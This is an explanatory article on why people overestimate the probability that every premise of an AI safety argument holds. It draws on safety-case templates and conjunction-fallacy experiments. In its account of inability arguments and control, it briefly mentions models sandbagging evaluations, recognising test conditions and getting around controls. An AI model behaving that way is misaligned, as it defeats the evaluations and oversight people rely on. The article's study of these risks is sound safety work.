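# Overestimating the probability that every premise of an AI safety argument holds

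## What an inability argument claims and how the probabilities of its premises combine

An inability argument claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm, such as helping an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. If that is true, the developer need not show that the system is well behaved or that its safeguards hold. But the developer must show that the tests covered the right dangers, that the testers elicited the system's best performance, and that the result will still hold some months after release. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails. Confidence in the argument should therefore match the probability that all its claims are true, and experiments since about 1970 have found that people tend to overestimate such probabilities.

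An inability argument can be all or part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety cases to the most capable AI models, dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Normally the developer writes the safety case and someone else judges it, but the developer's own staff also have to judge it before they put it forward. An assessor is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who judges how likely the argument is to be right.

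Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four possible grounds for calling an AI system safe. Besides inability, these are control (the system could do harm, but surrounding measures prevent it), trustworthiness (it could do harm but reliably does not) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it). The researchers expected developers to rely on these grounds in roughly that order as systems grow more capable, and some of that shift is now visible. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks an earlier Google DeepMind safety case that relied on inability arguments. The doubts left open in its review include the possibility that a model might recognise test conditions and change its behaviour, and that added tools and memory might supply a capability missing from the tested version. According to the paper,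 many such doubts would defeat an inability argument on its own, so the new case relies mostly on control. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, however, a control argument itself contains an inability argument, namely that neither users nor the AI system can get around the controls.

### The cyber template

The most detailed public example of an inability argument is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. They chose inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and because developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out.

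The template is a tree of claims. The top claim is too broad for anyone to test directly, and each level below replaces it with more specific claims, until they are narrow enough for evidence to support. Most steps are either decompositions, in which the developer breaks a claim into parts that together make it up, or substitutions, in which the developer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to measure. Any claim that the conclusion depends on is a premise. Writers on safety cases call premises subclaims, or side-claims when they are supporting assumptions that justify one of the steps.

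Goemans and colleagues first divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks they describe risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, the AI system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The non-expert has student-level knowledge and a budget of up to $1,000, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. A developer would test the easiest risk models first, since a system that doesn't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

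Evaluators cannot attack a real power grid, so they need proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and finds a hidden string. The claim "the system cannot uplift this attacker" then becomes "the system did not reach the apprentice's score on these exercises". The substitution is sound only if failure on the exercises implies failure in the field and the threshold score is right. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how unaided people at each skill level perform, but volunteers in a study may not share real attackers' motives or constraints.

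A low score on the test may mean that the system lacks the skill or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. Evaluators therefore have to work hard at capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance by improving the prompts, giving the model tools and training it further on worked examples. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the models available when they wrote were very unlikely to be capable of this.

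Side-claims appear at every level of the tree, and some are more secure than others. The claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all cyberattacks is true by definition, so it adds no doubt. Another side-claim is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important ways capability elicitation can fall short. Goemans and colleagues assume this one without evidence too, but it is a claim about the world and could be false. Their assumption that only the choice of tasks and threshold matters about the proxy tasks could also be false.

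The template treats each claim as binary, counting it as fully true once the developer has substantiated it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would have varying confidence in these claims, and they suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up the tree.

### An example with five premises

The much smaller argument below shows how that works. The argument and its numbers are invented for illustration. An assessor's doubt about a premise is one minus the probability they assign to it.

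| Premise | Probability | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the routes to harm | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The test tasks stand in for the real harm | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Capability elicitation was adequate | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| The evaluators measured the results correctly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The finding holds for the whole deployment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Clymer and colleagues' standard list for an inability argument contains most of these premises. Their version of the last one is that the AI system will stay incapable of the proxy tasks even as it learns or people modify it during deployment. They also ask that the developer's red team, the group that plays the attacker, be about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm. They expect this to be hard to justify, because users will wrap the model in extra software and a red team is unlikely to find the best such software for any given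 task.

Taken one at a time, the five figures look respectable. None is under 0.85 and the average is 0.91.

The assessor, though, needs the joint probability, the probability that all five premises hold. That event is a conjunction, meaning that several conditions all hold. The argument fails if at least one premise is false, so its failure is a disjunction, meaning that at least one of several conditions holds.

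The joint probability is the chance that all the premises hold and the argument therefore establishes its conclusion. The chance that the system lacks the dangerous capability is at least as high, because a system can be harmless even when a premise is false, as when a careless team tests a weak system. A joint probability of 0.62 therefore does not imply a 0.38 chance of catastrophe.

### From premise probabilities to a joint probability

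The five figures alone limit the joint probability to a range but do not determine it, because they do not measure whether the premises tend to fail together.

The upper end is the probability of the weakest premise. All five premises can be true only in cases where capability elicitation was adequate, so the joint probability cannot exceed 0.85:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≤ the smallest of P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ)

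The lower end comes from adding up the doubts. The chance that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, since the sum counts any case with two false premises twice. Here the doubts sum to 0.45, which leaves at least 0.55:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(A₁)) + (1 − P(A₂)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ))]

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is simply zero.

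Among 100 arguments with these same premise probabilities, capability elicitation would fall short in 15. If every other failure falls within those 15, 85 arguments hold. If no two failures fall on the same argument, the premises fail in 10, 10, 15, 5 and 5 separate arguments, and 55 hold. Both extremes are possible, so narrowing the range requires some knowledge of how the premises depend on each other.

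The lower bound is also an old result in logic. Patrick Suppes showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, a theorem set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). The entry also shows that small uncertainties in the premises can make the conclusion very uncertain only if there are many premises. If three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11. Adding a fourth premise with the same uncertainty keeps the argument valid but raises the limit to 4/11.

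Between the two ends lies the figure most people would compute. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them are true does not change the probability of the others, the joint probability is the product:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

An assessor who assigns each premise a probability of about 0.9 should assign the whole argument a probability not much above 0.6. Five premises at 0.95 each give 0.77, and fourteen give 0.49.

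Independence is a strong assumption, but there is a form of the product that does without it. The assessor needs conditional probabilities, where a conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that others are true. The first premise gets its plain probability, the second its probability given that the first is true, the third its probability given that the first two are true, and so on down the list:

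P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, gives the exact joint probability even when the premises are dependent. Suppose an assessor gives each of the first two premises an overall probability of 0.90, but thinks that a team with a sound threat model is more likely to have picked good test tasks, and so puts the second premise at 0.95 given the first. The joint probability of the two is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, where independence would give 0.81. Dependence of this sort is one legitimate reason for a joint estimate above the product of the overall probabilities. But conditional probabilities are harder to estimate. People are not used to questions such as "How likely is it that the finding holds for the whole deployment, given that the threat model, the tasks, the capability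 elicitation and the measurements were all in order?" An assessor who forgets the condition and answers with the overall probability is in effect assuming independence.

### A calculation on part of the cyber case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) carried out Goemans and colleagues' suggestion for the cyber template. It used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to safety cases, in which probabilities can be carried from premises to conclusion using either the product or the summed-doubts bound.

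They worked on a small fragment from the branch on novel attacks, which they had expanded themselves. Evaluators cannot test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so here the template relies on monitoring and response. The fragment's top claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days, which concerns the developer's speed more than any inability of the system. Its three subclaims are that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, that the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and that the system goes offline within one day after that. Each subclaim rests on evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, such as that tests of the shutdown procedure resembled real conditions. A seventh component is the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

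Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities for all seven, and stress that the details are hypothetical:

| Part of the fragment | Subclaim given its evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Safety case updated within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| System offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between the steps | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

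Multiplying the last column gives about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the summed-doubts bound is minus 0.5, which amounts to a lower bound of zero because a probability can't be negative. The true probability could be as high as 0.6, the probability of the weakest component, if the failures overlapped completely. These inputs are low, and 0.17 is not a finding about any actual AI system.

The second half of the exercise does not depend on the made-up inputs. Barrett and colleagues asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven components, if all were equally probable, to reach 95% for the fragment. Multiplying the probabilities gives 99.27%, and summing the doubts gives 99.29%. The two methods nearly agree because, when every doubt is tiny, the chance of two failures at once is negligible. The same calculation for the five-premise example gives about 99% per premise,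 compared with the 85 to 95% in the table. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely hard to justify for any claim in their fragment. The fragment is also only a small part of a much larger case, and they add that 95% may be too low where the possible harm is severe.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that the components are independent, because the same team and budget may support the monitoring, revision and shutdown. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying the probabilities requires it. The summed-doubts bound holds however the premises are related.

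They also point out that each uncertain claim added to a safety case lowers the total probability, so a more thorough case tends to score worse than a sketchy one. This is partly an artefact. Splitting a claim into smaller steps should leave its probability unchanged if the conditional probabilities of the steps are right. If the total falls, the assessor has been too harsh on the steps or has ignored how they depend on each other. But when the developer writes down an assumption that was missing before, the drop is a correction, because the earlier figure had in effect given that assumption a probability of one.

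Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to compensate for the first effect. Its creators attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. They have since proposed a new method, which *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) describes as treating subclaims differently according to how much they depend on one another.

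## What it means to overestimate a conjunction, and the evidence from games of chance

An assessor who has read the whole argument may directly judge how likely it is that everything in it holds, rather than multiply the premises' probabilities. Even an assessor who does multiply can get too high a figure. The invented five-premise argument, with premises at 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, can illustrate three separate errors.

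If the assessor puts the joint probability at 0.90, the estimates are inconsistent, because the joint probability cannot exceed the 0.85 that the assessor gave to adequate capability elicitation. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. It is best known from the Linda problem, in which many people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

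Now suppose the assessor says 0.80. This is lower than the probability of any single premise, so there is no conjunction fallacy, and it lies within the range of 0.55 to 0.85 that the five figures allow. But if the assessor regards the premises as independent, multiplying the five figures gives 0.62, so 0.80 is 0.18 too high. A reviewer could easily miss this, because 0.80 looks like a sensible reduction from the premises' average probability of 0.91.

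An assessor can also multiply correctly, arrive at 0.62 and still be wrong because the probabilities assigned to the premises are too high. If the premises should have been assigned 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, the joint probability would be about 0.39. Only better evidence about the premises would correct this error, since the method of combining them is already sound.

### Coherence and correspondence

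Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, distinguish two standards for judging an estimate. An estimate is coherent if, together with the person's other estimates, it obeys the laws of probability. It meets the standard of correspondence if it matches the facts.

The estimate of 0.90 is incoherent, and so is 0.80 if the assessor thinks the premises are independent. Anyone can check this from the assessor's answers without knowing anything about the AI system. The product, 0.62, is coherent, but it fails on correspondence if the premises are less likely to be true than the assessor believes. An assessor who rates every premise too low, then gives the conjunction a higher probability than those ratings allow, is incoherent but might still reach the right number because the errors cancel.

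To test correspondence, researchers have to know the true probability. Nilsson and colleagues treat a probability as a long-run frequency. If half the marbles in one box are black and 80% of those in another are, then drawing one from each box will produce two black marbles 40% of the time over many draws. Nobody can count outcomes this way for the claim that a threat model covers the routes to harm from one particular AI system. Games of chance are useful because the experimenter sets the probability of each part and the parts are physically independent, so the right answer is the product of their probabilities. The experimenter can also ask about each part separately, to see whether people misjudge the parts or only their combination.

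### Early experiments with bets and estimates

In 1969, Paul Slovic compared two kinds of gamble that were equally likely to win. One paid out if a single event happened, and the other paid out only if four events all happened. For example, a single event with probability 0.24 could be paired with four events with probability 0.70 each. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, reports that Slovic's subjects were much less willing to play the single-event gamble than the four-event one.

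Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, were interested in situations where success depends on a correct choice at each of several more or less independent stages, such as choosing the transport for each leg of a journey. According to Fischhoff, when three events each had a probability of 0.5, their subjects on average put the probability of all three happening at 0.30, when the true figure is 0.125. When each event had a probability of 0.25, they said 0.11, and the true figure is 0.016. The same three researchers published a paper in 1972 that they presented as a confirmation. Cohen and colleagues also mention earlier experiments suggesting that many people add the chances at the different stages instead of multiplying them. Adding cannot explain the averages Fischhoff reports, since it would give 1.5 and 0.75. The subjects did lower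 their estimates below the probability of a single event, but not by nearly enough.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes one of these choices, which used two bags of marbles. In one bag, half the marbles were red, and a bet on it won if a single draw came up red. In the other, 90% were red, and a bet on it won if seven draws in a row came up red, with the marble put back after each draw. The probability of seven reds is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48, so the half-red bag was the slightly better bet, but a significant majority preferred the seven draws.

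Bar-Hillel also tested the opposite case. A third bag was only 10% red, and a bet on it won if at least one of seven draws was red. The probability of seven misses is again 0.48, so this bet wins with probability 0.52, but most subjects preferred the single draw at 0.50. Similarly, if an argument relies on seven independent premises, each with a 0.10 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 0.52. Most of these subjects acted as if such a chance were below one half.

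Bets like these show the direction of the error but are a poor measure of its size. The options differ by only two percentage points, and some people may have found seven draws more entertaining than one.

### Fischhoff's spinners

Fischhoff instead asked his subjects, recruited through a University of Oregon student newspaper, for numerical estimates. He showed them drawings of three spinners, each a circle with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. He chose spinners because people know them from children's games and television quiz shows, and because decision analysts already used them when asking clients for probabilities.

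Fischhoff used 12 sets of three spinners. The true probability of each set was 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002, and he built each of these values in four ways, from three equal sectors to three very unequal ones. For example, three spinners that are each half black give 0.125, and so do spinners that are 0.25, 0.595 and 0.841 black. The instructions explained how to express small chances, such as writing 0.006 for six times in 1,000 spins.

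Each subject saw one of four presentations. The basic group saw plain spinners. A lottery group imagined winning $100 if all three arrows stopped in the black. For a sequential lottery group, the spinners turned one at a time and the game ended at the first miss. The last group saw only numbers, such as chances of 60%, 35% and 71% for three events. An assessor looking at a list of premise probabilities is in much the same position as this group.

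Fischhoff first checked for the conjunction fallacy. For the groups that saw spinners, he let an estimate exceed the smallest spinner's true probability by up to 0.02, in case people had misjudged the size of the sector. Even so, only 22.3% of the 210 subjects passed this check on all 12 sets. He had not designed the study to demonstrate incoherence, and he writes that the result surprised him and complicated his analysis.

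Most people either followed the rule or broke it fairly consistently. Fischhoff called subjects coherent if they broke it on at most two of the 12 sets and noncoherent if they broke it on ten or more. 45.2% were coherent and 26.7% were noncoherent. The bare-numbers group split most sharply, with 16 coherent subjects, 16 noncoherent ones and four in between. Eleven of those 36 people rated the conjunction as more likely than its least likely part every time, although that part's probability was printed in front of them.

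The average estimates were far too high, and worst for the smallest probabilities. The last column comes from a later version of the task about a leaking landfill:

| True probability | Spinner and number groups, all subjects | Coherent subjects | Noncoherent subjects | Landfill version, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
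| 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Coherent subjects did much better, partly because Fischhoff classed people as coherent only if their answers stayed low enough. They were nearly right about the most likely sets but still rated the 0.002 sets more than seven times too high. The largest true probability is about 60 times the smallest, but their estimates for the two differed only by a factor of ten. So people can obey the rule that a conjunction cannot be more likely than its least likely part and still overestimate it, like the assessor who answers 0.80 when the product is 0.62.

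Few subjects answered like the overall average, which combines groups that answered in quite different ways. Fischhoff suspected that the groups differed in their training in fields such as mathematics and engineering. His evidence was indirect. Women made up 72% of the noncoherent subjects and 49% of the coherent ones, and he guessed that the women had less of this training.

The four presentations did not consistently change the size of the estimates, but they did affect the share of people whose estimates were coherent, which ranged from 36% in the lottery group to 55% with plain spinners. Fischhoff had thought that the prospect of $100 might push the estimates up through wishful thinking, but it did not. However, the money was imaginary, and he suggested repeating the test with real stakes. A developer who wants to release a model has real stakes, so this result is only weak evidence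 that wishful thinking plays no part in a safety assessment.

#### Where the error arises

To check whether people had misjudged the spinners themselves, Fischhoff also showed the three spinner groups each spinner alone. Their estimates were mostly accurate, so the errors with three spinners came from combining the probabilities. On average they put a half-black spinner at about 0.49 and one with a sector of 0.125 at about 0.12. They overrated only the smallest sectors, and even there a single spinner with a 0.002 sector got an average estimate of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.08 for three spinners with the same joint probability. Coherent and noncoherent subjects rated the single spinners about equally well.

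Another possibility is that people understood the chances but could not express them as numbers. Noncoherent subjects gave probabilities about five times as high as coherent subjects did but offered only about twice as much money to play, which hints at this explanation.

Fischhoff gave another group of subjects blank circles and asked them to colour in three spinners that would give a stated chance of winning. This way they had to understand a probability but not produce one. For three equal spinners to all land on black 25% of the time, each must be 63% black. On average people made them about 38% black, which wins only about 5.6% of the time. For a 12.5% chance, they coloured about 21% of each spinner when 50% was needed. They made the lotteries too hard to win because they did not realise how unlikely it is that three uncertain events will all happen.

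Fischhoff then asked people for versions that would look as attractive as possible with the same chance of winning. They tended to make the first spinner the most generous, apparently expecting players to be swayed by what they saw first.

These results agree well with those of the earlier studies. Fischhoff's subjects rated three half-black spinners at 0.34, close to the 0.30 that Cohen and colleagues had found. For three events with a probability of 0.25 each, the average estimates were 0.11 in Cohen and colleagues' study, 0.15 in Bar-Hillel's and 0.13 in Fischhoff's, but the correct answer is 0.016.

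#### Landfills and events of the subjects' own choosing

Real premises differ from spinners, but two further conditions were somewhat closer to real life. A survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency had used a pair of spinners to explain the risk from hazardous waste, and members of the public in focus groups had said they were happy with the spinners. Fischhoff adapted the idea to three steps: chemicals leak from a landfill, a person is exposed to them, and that person falls ill. Half the forms described the risk to the subject personally, and the other half described the risk to some individual.

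Of the 115 people in this condition, about half were coherent, and their estimates were almost identical to those for plain spinners. It made no difference whether the person at risk was the participant or somebody else. So linking the three steps in a sensible story neither improved nor worsened the estimates.

In the last condition, 43 people invented their own events, such as an international event with a 75% chance or a weather event with a 5% chance. Fischhoff told them to make the events unrelated, then asked how likely three of them were to happen together. He thought people might have a better feel for events they had thought of themselves, but they did not. One combination joined events with probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.75. Their product is 0.013, but the average answer was 0.184, more than three times the probability of the least likely event. Only about a third of the subjects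 were coherent on all four of their combinations.

All 43 had filled in a landfill form earlier in the session, and those who broke the rule often on that form tended to break it often here too (correlation 0.58). This suggests the error depends at least as much on the person as on the wording. A panel of reviewers might therefore include some who make the error almost every time and others who rarely do.

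#### The chance that something happens

An inability argument fails if at least one premise is false, so it matters how people judge the probability of a disjunction. Fischhoff asked how likely it was that at least one of the 12 three-spinner sets would come up all black. The true answer was 0.455, and the four groups' average answers ranged from 0.35 to 0.54. These were close to the truth only because two errors offset each other. The groups overestimated the probability for each set, but their answers for the disjunction were lower than the 0.72 to 0.84 that their own estimates implied.

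However, when he showed the subjects the 12 single spinners and asked for the chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black, they said 0.67 on average. Their own estimates for the separate spinners implied 0.996. So they put the chance that all 12 arrows would miss at about one in three, when their separate estimates implied about one in 250.

### When every part is likely

Fischhoff chose to study unlikely conjunctions. The most likely one had a true probability of 0.125, and few of the spinners were more than 60% black. Premises in a safety argument are different, because a developer would not put forward a premise it thought improbable.

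The size of Fischhoff's effect therefore cannot carry over. His subjects overestimated the moderate probabilities by a factor of about two and the tiny ones by a factor of 10 to 100. Doubling the five-premise example's 0.62 would give a probability above one. There is much less evidence on whether people still overestimate at all when the parts are likely.

Bar-Hillel's seven draws are the closest match to an argument with several likely premises, because each draw had a 0.9 chance of success and most people still overestimated the chance that all seven would succeed. Nilsson and colleagues also included likely events. They showed 29 students at the University of Basel five on-screen boxes of marbles, in which 95%, 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the marbles were solid and the rest striped. The students learned the proportions by watching samples, then estimated the chance of, for example, drawing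 a solid marble from one box and a striped one from another. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The students' estimates for pairs of marbles were 0.18 too high on average, and about half of them were conjunction fallacies. For single marbles, the average error was 0.03. After a second round of samples, their estimates for single marbles were more accurate, but their estimates for pairs were still 0.17 too high. If assessors behave the same way, testing each premise further would not by itself correct how they combine the premises.

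That average also includes unlikely pairs, though. Two solid marbles from the two 95% boxes have a true probability of about 0.90, so nobody can overestimate it by more than 0.10. The students also rated each of those boxes too low, at about 0.83. Most of the overestimation must have come from less likely pairs.

Similar evidence comes from *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), which summarises earlier experiments. People committed the conjunction fallacy most often when one event was likely and the other unlikely, less often when both were likely, and least often when both were unlikely. On that evidence, an assessor with five strong premises is less likely to give an answer like 0.90 than one with a mixture of strong and weak premises. But counts of the conjunction fallacy do not include answers like 0.80.

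Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025) ran a more direct test in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*. They showed 162 people a jar of 90 blue balls and 10 yellow ones and asked for the chances of particular sequences of three draws, again with each ball going back into the jar. People overestimated every sequence that contained a yellow ball, but did not overestimate three blue balls in a row, which has a true probability of 0.729. Abel and colleagues describe a general reluctance to give extreme answers, which leads people to overestimate small joint probabilities and, to a lesser degree, underestimate large ones. If assessors share this reluctance, then for a short argument with strong premises, they might estimate the probability that every premise holds about correctly, or even too low.

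Abel and colleagues' result is compatible with Bar-Hillel's, since three draws at 0.9 leave a joint probability well above one half, while seven bring it just below. Abel and colleagues also asked about the sequences with yellow balls, which may have reminded people how a run of blue could fail, whereas Bar-Hillel's subjects only chose between bets. The five-premise argument, at 0.62, falls between the two cases, and Nilsson and colleagues' averages do not show results for conjunctions of that size separately. An argument with fourteen premises at 0.95 each is about as likely to hold as Bar-Hillel's seven draws were to come up red.

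## The conjunction fallacy in judgements of real events and by experts

Researchers can check judgements for coherence even when nobody knows the true probability, as with the premises of a safety argument. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people obey the rule that a conjunction cannot be more probable than any of its parts. They used dozens of problems about personality, illness, sport, crime and world politics, with more than 3,000 subjects.

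### The Linda problem

In the best-known problem, subjects read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The subjects then ranked eight statements about her present life by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

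Tversky and Kahneman used two designs. In the within-subjects design, each person's list included both statements. In the between-subjects design, one group's list included the feminist bank teller and another group's list included the plain bank teller, so nobody could compare them. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to break the conjunction rule in the between-subjects design and to follow it when they saw both statements. But students with no training in statistics gave the same average ranks in both designs, 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

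In the within-subjects design, 89% of these students ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the rule:

| Version of the Linda question | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
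|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Rate both, with the plain statement changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | 56% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |

They also showed 58 students an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument was more convincing to 65% of the students.

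Statistical training made a difference only when people could compare the two statements directly, without distractions. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that training does not change the intuition but helps people recognise that the conjunction rule overrides it. They considered the between-subjects design closer to everyday life, where people rarely get both versions of a claim to compare. A reviewer who receives one finished safety case also lacks a second version to compare. However, Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they warn that their percentages do not show how common it is elsewhere.

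### Physicians and forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman also tested experts in their own fields. They gave 103 internists from the Boston area short case descriptions, such as a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gallbladder operation. The internists ranked six possible conditions by how likely the patient was to experience them. Shortness of breath is typical of such a clot and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems of this kind, 91% on average ranked the typical and the unusual symptom together as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

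The instructions said that a patient could have several of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 physicians whom the researchers asked said they had taken a listed symptom to be one of possibly several. This counts against the defence that they read "partial paralysis" as partial paralysis alone. When another 24 physicians discussed their own responses, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they did not defend their answers.

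Medical expertise clearly did not protect these physicians from the conjunction fallacy. But they gave ranks, which don't show how far off their probabilities were, and every problem paired a likely symptom with a very unlikely one, the kind of mixture with which people commit the fallacy most often. A safety argument whose premises are all strong is quite different from these problems, although one with a single weak premise among strong ones is closer.

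The forecasters were 115 participants in a 1982 congress on forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten.) The forecasters also gave average estimates of 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

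No forecaster gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version. The averages cannot both be right, but they don't show which one is wrong. Forecasters who read only about a suspension may have failed to think of an invasion that could lead to it, in which case 0.14% was too low. Students similarly gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the reminder that an earthquake could cause a flood.

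The forecasters answered on a scale of nine categories, the highest of which was "50% or more". The experiment therefore shows that experts can be incoherent about rare events, but it could not have detected an error about safety-argument premises that each have a probability of 0.9.

### Why added detail can persuade

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda answers by representativeness, which is how well a case matches one's picture of a person, group or process. People often judge probability by this match, which is usually a reasonable guide because typical things tend to be common. But a more representative case can be less probable. Most of one group of Stanford students thought that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female student there than weighing more than 135 pounds, although most of another group knew that more of the women were in the heavier range.

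Adding "active feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit Linda better but apply to fewer people. When the researchers asked students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. The average ranks for resemblance and for probability were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). When the researchers left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

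Adding a detail can also make an event seem more probable by suggesting a cause. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man in a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the statement about age referred to a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. In another problem, about a runner trying to beat four minutes for the mile, 48% thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and beat four minutes than to do either one, because each outcome made the other seem more likely.

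Jönsson and Shogenji (2019), in *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence*, propose that a single factor, how well the claims fit together, explains both kinds of case.

#### Crimes and motives

Jurors often have to judge claims with several parts, for example that the defendant did the act and intended the result. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a similar task. The students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. One group's list included the claim that he had killed an employee, and the other's included the claim that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second group. The motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so adding it can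 only make the claim less probable.

From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive tends to raise an act's judged probability when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself and would not have occurred to the reader. A lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about the motive or method can therefore make a case more convincing while making it less likely to be true. They thought the consequences for trials deserved careful study. Their subjects were students who read a paragraph and heard no witnesses, opposing lawyer or judge's instructions, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect on verdicts.

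### The dispute over wording

Critics object that many of these people may have given a sensible answer to a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, note that "probable" in ordinary language can also mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. They use the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. The conjunction rule settles the Linda question without the sketch, so a mathematical reading would make the sketch pointless. On this account, subjects look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the sketch relevant, such as "plausible", and Linda is more plausible as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller.

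To find out what people took "probability" to mean, Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich answer the Linda question and then explain the word to an imaginary person with limited German. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample is small, and because the students explained the word after giving their rankings, some may have chosen a meaning that fitted their answer.

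A second experiment does not have that weakness. Some students rated how typical Linda was of each group before answering the probability question, which gave the sketch a use. Hertwig and Gigerenzer expected these students to conclude that "probable" must mean something other than typical. The share who broke the conjunction rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud as they worked. The researchers had no explanation for the larger drop among those who thought aloud. They also found that very few people broke the rule when asked how many of 200 such women were bank tellers.

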